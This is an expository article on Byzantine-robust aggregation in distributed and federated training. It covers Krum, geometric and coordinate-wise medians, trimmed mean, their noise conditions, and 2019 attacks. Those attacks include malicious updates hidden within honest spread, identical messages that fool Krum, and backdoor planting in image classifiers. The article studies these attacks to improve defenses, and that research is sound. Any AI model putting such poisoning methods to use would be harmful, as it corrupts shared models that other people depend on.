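# Stochastic gradient noise and the detection of malicious updates under robust aggregation

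## How a server combines noisy gradients from workers it cannot trust

Distributed training fits one machine-learning model using many computers. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a long list of numbers, to reduce a loss F, which measures the model's error on data. Each computer, or worker, uses some of the data to compute how the parameters should change, and a central server combines the results to update the model. The workers can be machines in one data centre. In federated learning, they are phones or other devices that keep their owners' data and send only the computed updates to the server.

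The server has little control over what the workers send. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) point out in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* that attackers can easily reprogram data owners' devices and control them completely. Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send any message, whether through malice or a fault. Such a worker can be hard to detect because each honest worker computes on its own random sample of data, so honest messages vary and a malicious message can fall within their range.

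### One training round

The usual description of a round follows Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. There are n workers, of which f are Byzantine. In round t the server sends the current parameters, $x_t$, to all of them. An honest worker draws a random sample of data and computes the gradient of the loss on it, a vector with one entry per parameter that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. This is a stochastic gradient: correct on average, but off in any single draw. A Byzantine worker sends whatever vector it likes. The server feeds the n messages into an aggregation rule A and takes a step of size γ against the result:

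$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma \, A(m_1, \dots, m_n)$$

In ordinary training A is the plain average, and one Byzantine worker is enough to take it over. Suppose worker n wants the average to equal some vector U. It sends

$$m_n = nU - (m_1 + \dots + m_{n-1})$$

and the n messages now sum to nU. Setting U to zero freezes the model where it stands, which is the case that Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, use as their example. Fixed weights don't help either. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single Byzantine worker controls any weighted sum in which all the weights are non-zero. The server could give the culprit a weight of zero, but then it would have to know who the culprit is.

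### Four robust rules on five numbers

Robust aggregation rules replace the average with an estimate that a minority of workers can't move arbitrarily far, whatever they send. Suppose a model has one parameter and five workers, one of them Byzantine. The honest workers send 9.4, 9.8, 10.1 and 10.7, which average 10. The Byzantine worker sends 6. The plain average of all five is 9.2, which looks harmless, but the same worker could have made it 0 by sending −40, or −192 by sending −1000.

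The **geometric median** is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the messages:

$$\arg\min_y \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y - m_i \rVert$$

In this example, the minimiser is 9.8, where the distances sum to 5.4, compared with 5.6 at 10. The distances must not be squared, because squaring gives a distant message much more influence and makes the minimiser the plain average again.

The **coordinate-wise median** takes the ordinary median of each entry of the vectors separately. With a single parameter it equals the geometric median, so it is also 9.8. In higher dimensions the two can differ substantially. If three workers send (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), the coordinate-wise median is the zero vector, although every worker sent a vector of length 1. The geometric median is (⅓,⅓,⅓), which is also the average.

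The **trimmed mean** also works entry by entry, dropping a fixed share of the values from the top and bottom and averaging the rest. Dropping one value at each end removes 6 and 10.7 and leaves an average of 9.77. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the trimmed mean together with the coordinate-wise median.

**Krum**, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues introduced, outputs the message with the lowest score, unchanged. A message's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. Ties go to the worker with the smallest identifier. With five workers (n = 5), one of them Byzantine (f = 1), each score uses two neighbours. Krum outputs 9.8, which scores 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. The runner-up, 10.1, scores 0.45, and the malicious 6 scores 26.

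Krum compares each message only with its nearest neighbours to stop collusion. Two Byzantine workers out of seven could defeat a rule that picked the message with the smallest total squared distance to *all* the others. If the five honest messages lie near 10 and sum to 50, one attacker can send 550 and the other 100. The average of all seven is then exactly 100, and since the average minimises the sum of squared distances, the rule picks the second attacker's message. Krum would count only the three nearest neighbours of each message, so the message at 550 would not affect the honest scores.

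If the Byzantine worker in the five-worker example sends −1000 instead of 6, none of the four outputs changes. For the geometric median, Chen and colleagues give a general form of this protection. If a share 1 − δ of the messages lies within a distance r of some point, with δ below one half, then the geometric median lies within C·r of that point, where

$$C = \frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

C is about 2.7 when one worker in five is Byzantine, and 6 when two in five are. The bound depends on how far the honest messages scatter, which determines the radius r, but not on where the malicious messages lie.

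### Where honest messages get their spread

Two sources of spread need separate names because the server's operator can address one much more easily than the other.

Sampling noise arises when a worker computes its gradient on a random sample of its data. Suppose a worker holds a large data set in which a quarter of the points give a gradient of 4, a quarter 8, a quarter 11 and a quarter 17. Its full gradient, the average over all its data, is 10. If the worker draws one point per round and sends its gradient, the expected squared distance from 10 is 22.5. This is the sampling noise, σ². If the worker instead draws b points independently and sends their average gradient, σ² is divided by b and the typical distance by the square root of b. With a batch size of 100, σ² falls from 22.5 to 0.225 and the typical distance from about 4.7 to about 0.47, but the worker has to compute a hundred times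 as many gradients per round.

Data difference, ζ², is what remains when every worker uses all of its data. A phone whose owner writes in another language has a different full gradient from its neighbours, and no batch size will change that. Formally it is the mean squared distance between the honest workers' full gradients and their average:

$$\zeta^2 = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \lVert \nabla F_i - \nabla F \rVert^2$$

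Here $F_i$ is the loss on worker $i$'s data and $F$ is the average of the honest workers' losses. For two honest workers with full gradients 7 and 13, $ζ^2 = 9$. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) warn in *Fixing by Mixing* that a server can mistake an honest worker with unusual data for a Byzantine one.

Sampling noise and data difference are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. In the setting of Yin and colleagues, all data come from one distribution, and every worker computes its gradient on its whole local store in every round, so there is no fresh sampling noise. But because the stores are finite, the full gradients still differ slightly, by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points per worker. The definitions above class this as data difference, even though it arises by chance and collecting more data reduces it.

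Wu and colleagues bound the effect of both on the geometric median. The expected squared distance between its output and the true gradient is at most

$$C^2\,(\sigma^2 + \zeta^2)$$

with the same C as before, and σ² averaged over the honest workers. With one Byzantine worker in five, C² is about 7; with two in five it is 36. So a larger Byzantine share multiplies whatever spread the honest workers already have, and a larger batch reduces only the σ² part.

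### The same malicious message at two noise levels

The first set of honest messages, 9.4 to 10.7, has exactly the spread that a batch of 100 gives in the data set just described. If the honest workers instead use single data points and send 4, 8, 11 and 17, while the Byzantine worker again sends 6, the honest average is still 10.

| Rule | Honest: 9.4, 9.8, 10.1, 10.7 | Honest: 4, 8, 11, 17 |
|---|---|---|
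| Plain average | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Geometric median | 9.8 | 8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 9.8 | 8 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.77 | 8.33 |
| Krum | 9.8 | 6 |

The two medians were 0.2 away from the honest average and are now 2 away. Krum does worst. It selects 6, which lies between 4 and 8 and has closer neighbours than any other message, giving it a score of 8 compared with 13 for the best honest message. The server therefore steps along the attacker's vector. These errors don't come from the particular honest values drawn, because the medians and Krum would have returned exactly 10 in both cases if the fifth worker had sent 10 each time.

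In the noisy case, the plain average comes closest to 10 against this message. A robust rule protects against the worst message, but it isn't guaranteed to beat the average against every mild one. The mild message harms Krum more than an extreme one would. If the Byzantine worker had sent −1000 to the noisy group, Krum would have output 8. Yin and colleagues point out that moderate malicious values are hard to detect and can still reduce accuracy considerably, and from 2019 on researchers built attacks that exploit this. Wu and colleagues compare a tight cloud and a loose cloud of honest gradients in two dimensions under the same attack. The gap between the geometric median and the honest mean is small for the tight cloud and large for the loose one.

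### Limiting influence without naming the culprit

The geometric median used by Wu and colleagues outputs a vector without identifying which workers are Byzantine. The literature still often describes robust aggregation as detection, and Wu and colleagues themselves write of distinguishing malicious messages from noisy honest ones.

The four rules share this more modest aim. As Allouah and colleagues define it, the server should estimate the average of the honest messages, and a rule is good if its output is close to that average. Discarding a message does not classify the worker as malicious. In the noisy example, the trimmed mean discards 4 and 17, both honest, and keeps the malicious 6, but its output is still the closest of the four to the honest average.

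Identifying the Byzantine worker is harder, and may be impossible within one round. A server that receives 4, 6, 8, 11 and 17, and knows only that at most one worker is Byzantine, cannot tell which. The honest average is 7.25 if the Byzantine worker sent 17 and 10.5 if it sent 4, so any output is at least 1.6 away from one of these averages. Allouah and colleagues prove that, in general, no rule can come arbitrarily close to the honest average for every possible set of messages. In the quiet example, the value 6 does stand out, but the server can act on that only if it knows roughly how far honest messages normally scatter.

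If a rule that limits influence gets one round wrong, the server takes one bad step, but if the server expels the wrong worker, it loses that worker's data for the rest of training. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, call the permanent removal of suspected workers "a decision of high risk". Expelling a Byzantine worker does end its interference, whereas one whose influence is only limited can still distort the update slightly in every round.

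### What the attackers know and can do

The usual threat model assumes that Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, see the honest workers' messages before choosing their own, and coordinate with each other. Chen and colleagues also give them all the data in the system and the server's random bits. This rules out averaging a random subset of the messages as a defense, since the attackers would know in advance which subset the server will draw. A real attacker who controls a few phones will rarely see this much, but researchers assume it because a guarantee against the all-knowing attacker also covers weaker ones.

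The number of Byzantine workers, f, must be less than half of the total, n, because otherwise the server could not distinguish them from the honest workers. For example, if two workers send 10 and two send −10, the server cannot determine from the messages which pair to follow. Krum has a slightly stricter requirement, 2f + 2 < n, and has to know f in advance. The trimmed mean needs a bound on f to decide how much to cut, while the two medians can run without one.

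Most authors also assume that the same workers are Byzantine throughout training, but Chen and colleagues let the attacker pick a new set in every round. If the set can change each round, a worker's record gives no information about its next message, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then converge to the optimum. The convergence result of Chen and colleagues is consistent with this, because it guarantees only that training reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum, with a size that depends on the amount of data. Fixed identities also require that one attacker can't pose as many workers, which an operator can ensure by registering participants beforehand.

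Analyses normally assume that the server can be trusted. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) drops this assumption and replicates the server. This takes at least 3f + 1 servers to tolerate f Byzantine servers, and at least 2f + 1 workers to tolerate f Byzantine workers. The rest of this account assumes one honest server that waits for all messages before taking a step. If a worker sends nothing, the server in Blanchard and colleagues' setup substitutes a zero vector. Their proof that Krum works also requires a limit on the size of the noise relative to the gradient.

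## The noise bound behind the guarantees of 2017 and 2018

Krum can output a malicious vector, as it did when the honest workers sent 4, 8, 11 and 17 and the attacker sent 6. Blanchard and colleagues therefore proved only that Krum's output points in a useful direction on average, as long as the honest messages scatter little compared with the length of the true gradient. This guarantee is weaker than always picking an honest message, but it is enough for training.

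### The guarantee for Krum

Let g be the true gradient at the current parameters. The theorem assumes that all honest workers draw their data independently from one distribution. Their messages then all have mean g, the data difference ζ² is zero, and the sampling noise σ² is the only source of spread. With 2f + 2 < n, the guarantee holds if

$$2\,\kappa(n,f)\,\sigma^2 < \lVert g\rVert^2, \qquad \kappa(n,f) = n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}$$

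El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020) write the condition this way in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, and Blanchard and colleagues give the same inequality with square roots. It is equivalent to requiring that the variance-norm ratio σ²/‖g‖² be below 1/(2κ). The constant κ(n,f) depends only on the numbers of workers and is unrelated to the κ that later papers use to grade robust rules.

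If it is, Krum's average output lies in the same half-space as g:

$$\langle \mathbb{E}[\text{Krum}],\, g\rangle \;\ge\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\lVert g\rVert^2 > 0, \qquad \sin\alpha = \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa(n,f)}\;\sigma}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

A small step against a vector lowers the loss if the vector is on g's side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to g, and raises it if the vector is on the other side. When the ratio is far below its limit, sin α is close to 0 and the average output is close to g. When the ratio is just below the limit, sin α is close to 1 and the theorem guarantees little more than that the average output is on g's side of the plane.

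The average here is over the honest workers' random samples, so Krum's output can still point away from the true gradient in a single round. A second part of the theorem limits the damage from such rounds by bounding the second, third and fourth moments of the output's length in terms of those of the honest gradients, which rules out rare but enormous outputs.

In the earlier example with five workers, 2κ is 18, so the limit is 1/18, or about 0.056. The true gradient is 10 and single data points have a variance of 22.5, so the ratio is 22.5/10², or 0.225, about four times the limit. A batch of five points lowers the ratio to 0.045, which is below the limit.

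### How the proof limits the attacker

The proof shows that Krum's average output lies within √(2κ)·σ of g. The dividing plane is ‖g‖ away from g, so the average output can't reach the plane if √(2κ)·σ < ‖g‖.

Blanchard and colleagues derive this distance by comparing the output with the average of its honest neighbours. A message's score is computed from n − f − 2 neighbours, at most f of which are Byzantine. At least n − 2f − 2 are therefore honest, and the requirement 2f + 2 < n ensures that there is at least one.

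The comparison is easy if Krum picks an honest message, because two independent honest messages have an expected squared distance of 2σ², and a message's nearest honest neighbours are on average no farther away than that. The proof sums this bound over all n − f honest workers without identifying which one Krum picked, and the sum gives the first term of κ.

Suppose Krum selects a malicious message B. The attackers can place B anywhere, but Krum selects it only if its score is no higher than that of any honest message. Malicious neighbours can't inflate the honest scores by much. Each honest message has f + 1 messages outside its neighbourhood, and only f workers are Byzantine, so at least one of the excluded messages is honest. Every neighbour, malicious or not, is at least as close as that one. Distances between honest messages therefore bound the honest scores, so they also bound B's score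 and its distance from its own honest neighbours.

The malicious case accounts for most of κ. With 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, it adds 1,705 to κ, while the honest case adds 14. One factor of f counts the malicious messages that might be selected, and the other counts the malicious neighbours that an honest message might have. The factor n − f − 1 arises because the proof replaces the distance to one excluded honest message with the sum of the distances to all the other honest messages. These bounds are loose, and Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether a smaller factor would be enough.

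The proof needs a correction because it assumes that the expected average of the honest neighbours is g. That would be true if the neighbours were chosen before they sent anything, but Krum chooses them based on the messages. In the noisy example, the winning 6 had the neighbours 4 and 8, which average 6, not 10. Accounting for the neighbours' distance from g adds σ·√((n−f)/(n−2f−2)) to the radius. For 25 workers with 5 attackers, this tightens the limit on the ratio from 1/127 to about 1/156, so the published constant is still a fair guide to the size of the requirement.

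### What the bound means in batch sizes

Blanchard and colleagues suggest meeting the condition with larger batches. If the ratio for a single data point is r, each honest worker needs a batch larger than 2κr.

Suppose r is 10, meaning that the variance of a one-point gradient is ten times the squared length of the true gradient. With n = 25 and f = 5, the ratio must be below about 1/127, so each worker needs 1,270 data points per round. With f = 11, the limit is about 1/3,438 and each worker needs 34,381. For comparison, CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs for testing image classifiers, has 60,000 images in total.

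Adding workers tightens the limit. If one worker in five is Byzantine, the limit falls from 1/127 with 25 workers to about 1/1,300 with 100. As workers are added, a plain average of honest messages would become more accurate, but Krum outputs a single message, and the proof sums over more candidates for it.

Other rules have weaker conditions. For the coordinate-wise median, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault cite a 2018 result by Cong Xie, Oluwasanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta:

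$$(n-f)\,\sigma^2 < \lVert g\rVert^2$$

Minimum-diameter averaging has an even looser bound. It examines every subset of n − f messages and averages the one whose two most distant members are closest together. On the quiet five-worker example, it drops the malicious 6 and returns exactly 10. On the noisy one, it keeps 4, 6, 8 and 11 and returns 7.25. The proof requires the standard deviation σ to be less than (n − f)/(2f) times the length of g. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* credits the proof to work from 2018.

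| Rule (n = 25) | Limit on σ²/‖g‖², f = 5 | Batch if r = 10 | Limit on σ²/‖g‖², f = 11 | Batch if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1/127 | 1,270 | 1/3,438 | 34,381 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1/20 | 201 | 1/14 | 141 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 4 | 3 | 0.40 | 25 |

The median's limits permit more noise with 11 attackers than with 5. But a guarantee against 11 attackers also covers 5, since six of the 11 could behave honestly, so the limit of 1/20 for 5 attackers is stricter than necessary. Differences between the rows may therefore reflect the proofs as much as the aggregation rules.

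Minimum-diameter averaging has a loose bound but takes a lot of computing time. Blanchard and colleagues considered choosing the subset with the smallest diameter and rejected it because the number of subsets grows exponentially. With 25 workers, there are 53,130 subsets if 5 are attackers and about 4.5 million if 11 are. With 51 workers and 24 attackers, there are about 230 trillion.

### Why the condition fails near an optimum

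At an optimum the true gradient is zero, but the gradients for individual data points usually still differ. The variance-norm ratio therefore grows without limit as training approaches the optimum, and no fixed batch size keeps it below 1/(2κ). The exception is when the noise also vanishes, for instance because the model fits every data point exactly.

The loss F(x) = x²/2 has gradient x. If σ is 0.1 after averaging over the batch, then with 25 workers, 5 of them attackers, Krum's condition holds only where |x| is greater than 1.13. With 11 attackers, it holds only where |x| is greater than 5.86. Workers need four times the batch size to halve the width of the region where the condition fails.

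Formally, the convergence theorem of Blanchard and colleagues shows that the gradient converges to zero, but it assumes the noise condition at every point, including points where the gradient is zero. They therefore interpret it as a guarantee that training reaches a basin in which ‖g‖ is at most √(2κ)·σ. Inside the basin, attackers can use the noise to bias Krum's choice. The theorem also assumes that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and that the loss slopes steadily back towards the centre when the parameters get very large.

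### Averaging in groups first

Chen and colleagues developed an early method that reduces the noise without extra computation by the workers. Before training starts, the server divides the n workers into k groups of equal size. In each round, it averages the gradients within each group and then takes the geometric median of the k averages. The result is the plain average when k = 1 and the ordinary geometric median when k = n.

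Averaging over m independent honest workers reduces the sampling noise to σ²/m. But a single Byzantine worker controls the average of its group. Attackers in f different groups control f of the k points that enter the median, so k must be greater than 2f. The table shows the effect of grouping for 24 workers. The last column gives the earlier bound on the geometric median's squared error, C² times the noise, for two attackers in separate groups.

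| Workers per group | Groups | Most attackers tolerated | Noise of an honest group | Error bound, 2 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 11 | σ² | 4.8σ² |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | σ²/2 | 3.1σ² |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | σ²/3 | 3.0σ² |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | σ²/4 | 4.0σ² |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | σ²/6 | none |

Groups of three lower the bound from 4.8σ² to 3.0σ², but they also cut the number of tolerable attackers from 11 to 3. Groups of four have a higher bound than groups of three and tolerate fewer attackers, because the two attackers control a third of the points and C rises faster than the noise falls.

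Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't require a small variance-norm ratio at every step, but it leaves a permanent error. Each worker uses all of its data in every round. With d parameters and N data points across all workers, the parameters end up within a distance of order √(dk/N) of the optimum. Setting k just above 2f gives an error of order √(df/N). The best possible order without attackers is √(d/N), so nine attackers increase the error by roughly a factor of three. Chen and colleagues note that this trade-off between accuracy and tolerated attackers might be an artifact of their proof.

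The theorem covers a narrower class of problems than Krum's. The loss must be strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single minimum, and each group needs considerably more data points than the model has parameters. Linear regression, the paper's worked application, can satisfy both requirements. Neural networks generally can't. Even a small one for MNIST has 79,510 parameters, more than the 70,000 images of handwritten digits in the dataset. Researchers later returned to the idea of averaging before applying a robust rule, calling it bucketing and drawing the groups at random.

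### Measurements in real training runs

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault measured the variance-norm ratio throughout training in 400 runs under attack. They trained two image classifiers:

- For MNIST, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. There were 51 workers, 12 or 24 of them Byzantine, and each gradient averaged 83 data points.
- For CIFAR-10, a convolutional network. There were 25 workers, 5 or 11 of them Byzantine, and each gradient averaged 50 data points.

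The runs covered two attacks published in 2019, two learning rates per model and attack, and three aggregation rules. The rules were the coordinate-wise median, a version of Krum that averages the n − f − 2 messages with the best scores, and Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly and then averages the values closest to the median in each coordinate. Bulyan has the same noise condition as Krum. Each combination used five random seeds to reduce the effect of chance.

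In 394 of the 400 runs, Krum's condition did not hold at any step. The other six runs all used CIFAR-10, and none met the condition for more than 4 of its 3,000 steps. The ratio was often 10 to 100 times too high, which would require CIFAR-10 batches of 500 to 5,000 points instead of 50. For the median, too, the variance was often at least ten times too large. The 400 runs include those with worker momentum, in which each worker sent a running average of its past gradients, which can lower the ratio.

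These are small models with small batches, and the settings closely follow those of the two papers that introduced the attacks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues infer that the condition probably failed in those papers' experiments too. If so, the successful attacks of 2019 don't contradict the theorems of 2017 and 2018, because the theorems apply only when the condition holds.

*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* directly tests larger batches, again on image classification, and reports the average ratio over the first 100 training steps for batches of up to 256 points. The ratio is the standard deviation divided by the gradient's length, although it is labeled "variance to norm". On this scale, the limit for Krum with 18 workers and 5 attackers is 0.08, the square root of 1/144.

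In the measurements, Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected messages, did not meet its limit even at a batch size of 256. Minimum-diameter averaging met its limit at a batch size of 32 with one attacker, but with five attackers it failed to do so even at 256. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, also found that minimum-diameter averaging met its condition at a batch size of 100 with one attacker, while Multi-Krum did not.

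If the measurement used 18 workers, as the quoted limit suggests, the failure with five attackers means that the squared ratio was above 1.69 at a batch size of 256, and therefore above 430 for single points. In that case, the r of 10 used for the table of batch sizes was a mild assumption, and Krum would have needed more than 60,000 data points per worker in each round. Later steps are also likely to be less favourable than the first 100, since gradients tend to shrink as training goes on.

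### Training can succeed when the condition fails

All of these noise conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the noise-to-gradient ratio is below the limit, the aggregate is guaranteed to point, on average, into the same half-space as the true gradient. Above the limit the guarantee no longer holds, but an attack may still fail and training may still succeed.

In the five-worker example with single data points, the ratio is four times too high for Krum's theorem to apply, yet Krum's output always has the correct sign. Every honest value is at least 4. A malicious value below all the honest ones always has a higher score than the smallest honest value, because it is farther from the second-smallest honest value, so Krum never selects it.

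Training also withstood some attacks when the guarantee did not apply. El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested two attacks. On CIFAR-10, one of them was extremely effective with 11 Byzantine workers out of 25 but had almost no effect with 5, although the condition was almost never met in either case. On MNIST, where the condition was never met, Bulyan combined with worker momentum lost only about 1% in accuracy to the other attack with 12 Byzantine workers out of 51. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that lowering the ratio can be enough to defend training against these attacks, even when it stays above the theoretical limit.

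In an experiment in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, an attack by 8 of 20 workers reduced the accuracy of a system using minimum-diameter averaging from 67% to around 40%. The paper attributes the loss mainly to the unmet noise condition, and larger batches did make the system more robust. But the damage became clear only when more than a fifth of the workers were Byzantine. Because a larger share of attackers does more harm at any noise level, the experiment can't separate the effect of noise from the effect of having more attackers.

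## Malicious updates within the spread of honest ones, 2019

Until 2019, most researchers assumed that a Byzantine worker had to send an extreme update to do damage. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, say that all earlier attacks and defenses made this assumption. It arose partly because training tolerates small random errors in the gradients and can even benefit from them. But random errors partly cancel out over many rounds, while small errors in a constant direction add up. Suppose each of 10,000 rounds adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ and a constant shift of 0.1σ. The shift is hard to see in any one round, but over all the rounds the noise adds up to about 100σ and the shift to 1,000σ.

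A year earlier, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) had already argued in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that guaranteed convergence is not enough when a model has many parameters. Krum uses only the overall distance between vectors, and an attacker can make a large change to one parameter without changing that distance very much. In the MNIST network with 79,510 parameters, if the noise is equally large in all of them, an honest vector's distance from the mean is about 282 times the typical error in a single parameter. They proposed Bulyan, which also compares the values of each parameter separately. The attack of Baruch and colleagues gets past Bulyan too, because its values are not outliers in any parameter.

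### What the two attacks have in common

Two attacks appeared in 2019, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that they have the same form. In each round, all Byzantine workers send the same vector, an estimate of the honest average plus a perturbation. Baruch and colleagues perturb each parameter by an amount that depends on how much the honest workers disagree about it. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) uses a perturbation that points against the gradient.

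The attacker doesn't need to see the honest messages if all workers draw their data from one distribution. A shared distribution usually helps the defense, but Baruch and colleagues point out that it also lets the corrupt workers estimate the average and spread of those messages from their own data.

### Accuracy lost in training

Baruch and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, which reached at most 59.6% accuracy without attackers. They corrupted 20% of the workers and kept the malicious values within the normal spread of honest ones. Their version of the trimmed mean averaged the values closest to the median.

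| Aggregation rule | Reported loss of accuracy | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |

The reported losses must be relative, since accuracy can't fall by 66 points from 59.6%. The last column converts them on that basis. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. Krum lost 33% of its accuracy even when only 5% of the workers were corrupt.

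The plain average did best because it dilutes the attack. If a fifth of the workers shift their values by some amount, the average moves by a fifth of that amount. The robust rules give moderate malicious values more weight because they discard honest values farther out. But the average is not a usable defense, since a single worker can set it to anything.

The damage depended on how much honest workers disagreed. In a separate test without a defense, all workers shifted their parameters. The largest shift reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 77.8% on MNIST, but from 59.6% to 17.5% on CIFAR-10. Baruch and colleagues explain that workers agree sooner on an easy task like MNIST, which leaves the attacker less room. The December 2019 conference version of *A Little Is Enough* reports that an attacker who controls fewer than 25% of the workers can reduce accuracy by 50% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

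An attacker can also use this room to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misclassify any image that carries a chosen mark. With 24% of the workers corrupt, the CIFAR-10 models classified 81% of marked images as the attacker wanted under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum. Accuracy on normal images fell by only 4 to 8 points. Plain averaging resisted this backdoor on CIFAR-10, but in another experiment on MNIST, a backdoor succeeded 100% of the time under plain averaging.

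A conference reviewer of *A Little Is Enough*, playing devil's advocate, asked whether the result was a tautology, since it shows that defenses fail when their assumptions do not hold. Measurements by El-Mhamdi and colleagues partly support this reading, because Krum's noise condition almost never held in their attacked runs. But the measurements also make the result more important in practice, because the assumptions failed in ordinary training setups.

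Both attacks are still standard tests. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses both, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) uses Baruch and colleagues' attack. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) cites the two attacks as evidence that a robust aggregation rule alone does not make training provably robust.

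### How a one-sided minority moves the median

Xie and colleagues give an example of how attackers can reverse the sign of the median. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction. This median is a value sent by an honest worker and lies only 0.2 from the honest average, but that is enough to change the sign because the average is only 0.1 from zero.

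The attackers don't need values as extreme as −4 and −2. If both send −0.11, the median is still −0.1, and the malicious values are only slightly farther from the honest average than the honest values −0.1 and 0.3 are. The plain average would be 0.016, which has the correct sign.

Xie and colleagues conclude that limiting the distance between the aggregation rule's output and the honest average is not enough. They propose requiring that the rule's average output not point against the true gradient. An error of a given size is more dangerous near an optimum, where the gradient is small.

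Their theorem about the median covers the largest possible minority, f attackers among n = 2f + 1 workers. The attackers can then make the median equal to either the smallest or the largest honest value. The smallest of k honest values with standard deviation s is always at least s/√(k−1) below their average. With 13 honest workers out of 25, this is 0.29s, so the attackers can make the output negative whenever the honest average is positive but smaller than 0.29s.

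Xie and colleagues state the theorem for the average output, with σ in place of s. This version fails for very skewed noise. Suppose honest workers send 1 with probability 0.99 and 101 with probability 0.01. The mean is 2 and 0.29σ is about 2.9, so the theorem's condition holds, but the median cannot be negative because every honest value is positive. For Gaussian noise the conclusion holds, because the smallest of 13 values lies on average 1.67σ below the mean.

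With many workers and Gaussian noise, the shift for smaller minorities follows from a simple count. Suppose all the attackers send values above the resulting median. Half of all messages lie below it, and these are all honest. Honest workers make up a share 1 − δ of the total, so the share of honest messages below the median is 1/(2(1−δ)). This gives

$$\text{shift} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\delta)}\right)$$

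where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution below z.

| Byzantine share δ | Shift of the median | Honest messages beyond the shifted median | Variance-norm ratio above which the sign can flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14σ | 44% | 51 |
| 0.2 | 0.32σ | 37.5% | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.57σ | 29% | 3.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.97σ | 17% | 1.1 |

The last column is for a model with one parameter. Moving the malicious values farther out doesn't increase the shift, so the attackers gain nothing by sending conspicuous values. At δ = 0.2, malicious values just above 0.32σ produce the full shift, and more than a third of the honest values are farther out on the same side. In a model with many parameters, the coordinate-wise median shifts by the same fraction of each parameter's standard deviation, and the total shift again has length 0.32σ.

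Xie and colleagues tested the median on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and a batch size of 50, repeating each experiment ten times. After some normal training, they replaced 12 randomly chosen gradients in every round with malicious vectors. Training failed when these vectors pointed against the honest average and stalled when they were all zero.

The stall follows from the definition of the median. With 12 zeros among 25 values, the median is zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. Even if each honest value has the correct sign with probability 0.9, all 13 are correct only about a quarter of the time.

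Yin and colleagues had not seen such failures in their experiments. Xie and colleagues think this is because the attackers in those experiments only changed the labels of training images, which probably put malicious values on both sides of the honest ones.

### Why Krum can prefer identical malicious messages

Krum scores each message by summing the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, and outputs the message with the lowest score. Attackers can lower their scores by sending identical messages, which are at distance zero from each other. In an example from Xie and colleagues, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average about 0.22, and three attackers all send −0.1. Each score uses four neighbours. A malicious message's neighbours are the other two malicious messages, which add nothing, and the honest values 0 and 0.02, which bring its score to 0.0244.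 The lowest-scoring honest message, 0, scores 0.0304, so Krum outputs −0.1. The median of the nine values is 0.02 and their average is 0.11, both with the correct sign.

If the attackers had sent −1 instead, their score would have been 2.04 and Krum would have output 0.14. Similarly, in the CIFAR-10 experiments with 11 attackers among 25 workers, Krum failed against short vectors pointing opposite to the honest average but withstood long ones. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum with a long opposite vector, which explains why they did not find the weakness.

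The advantage of sending identical messages grows with the number of attackers. With 11 attackers among 25 workers, each score uses 12 neighbours. A malicious message has 10 neighbours at distance zero, while an honest message usually has none.

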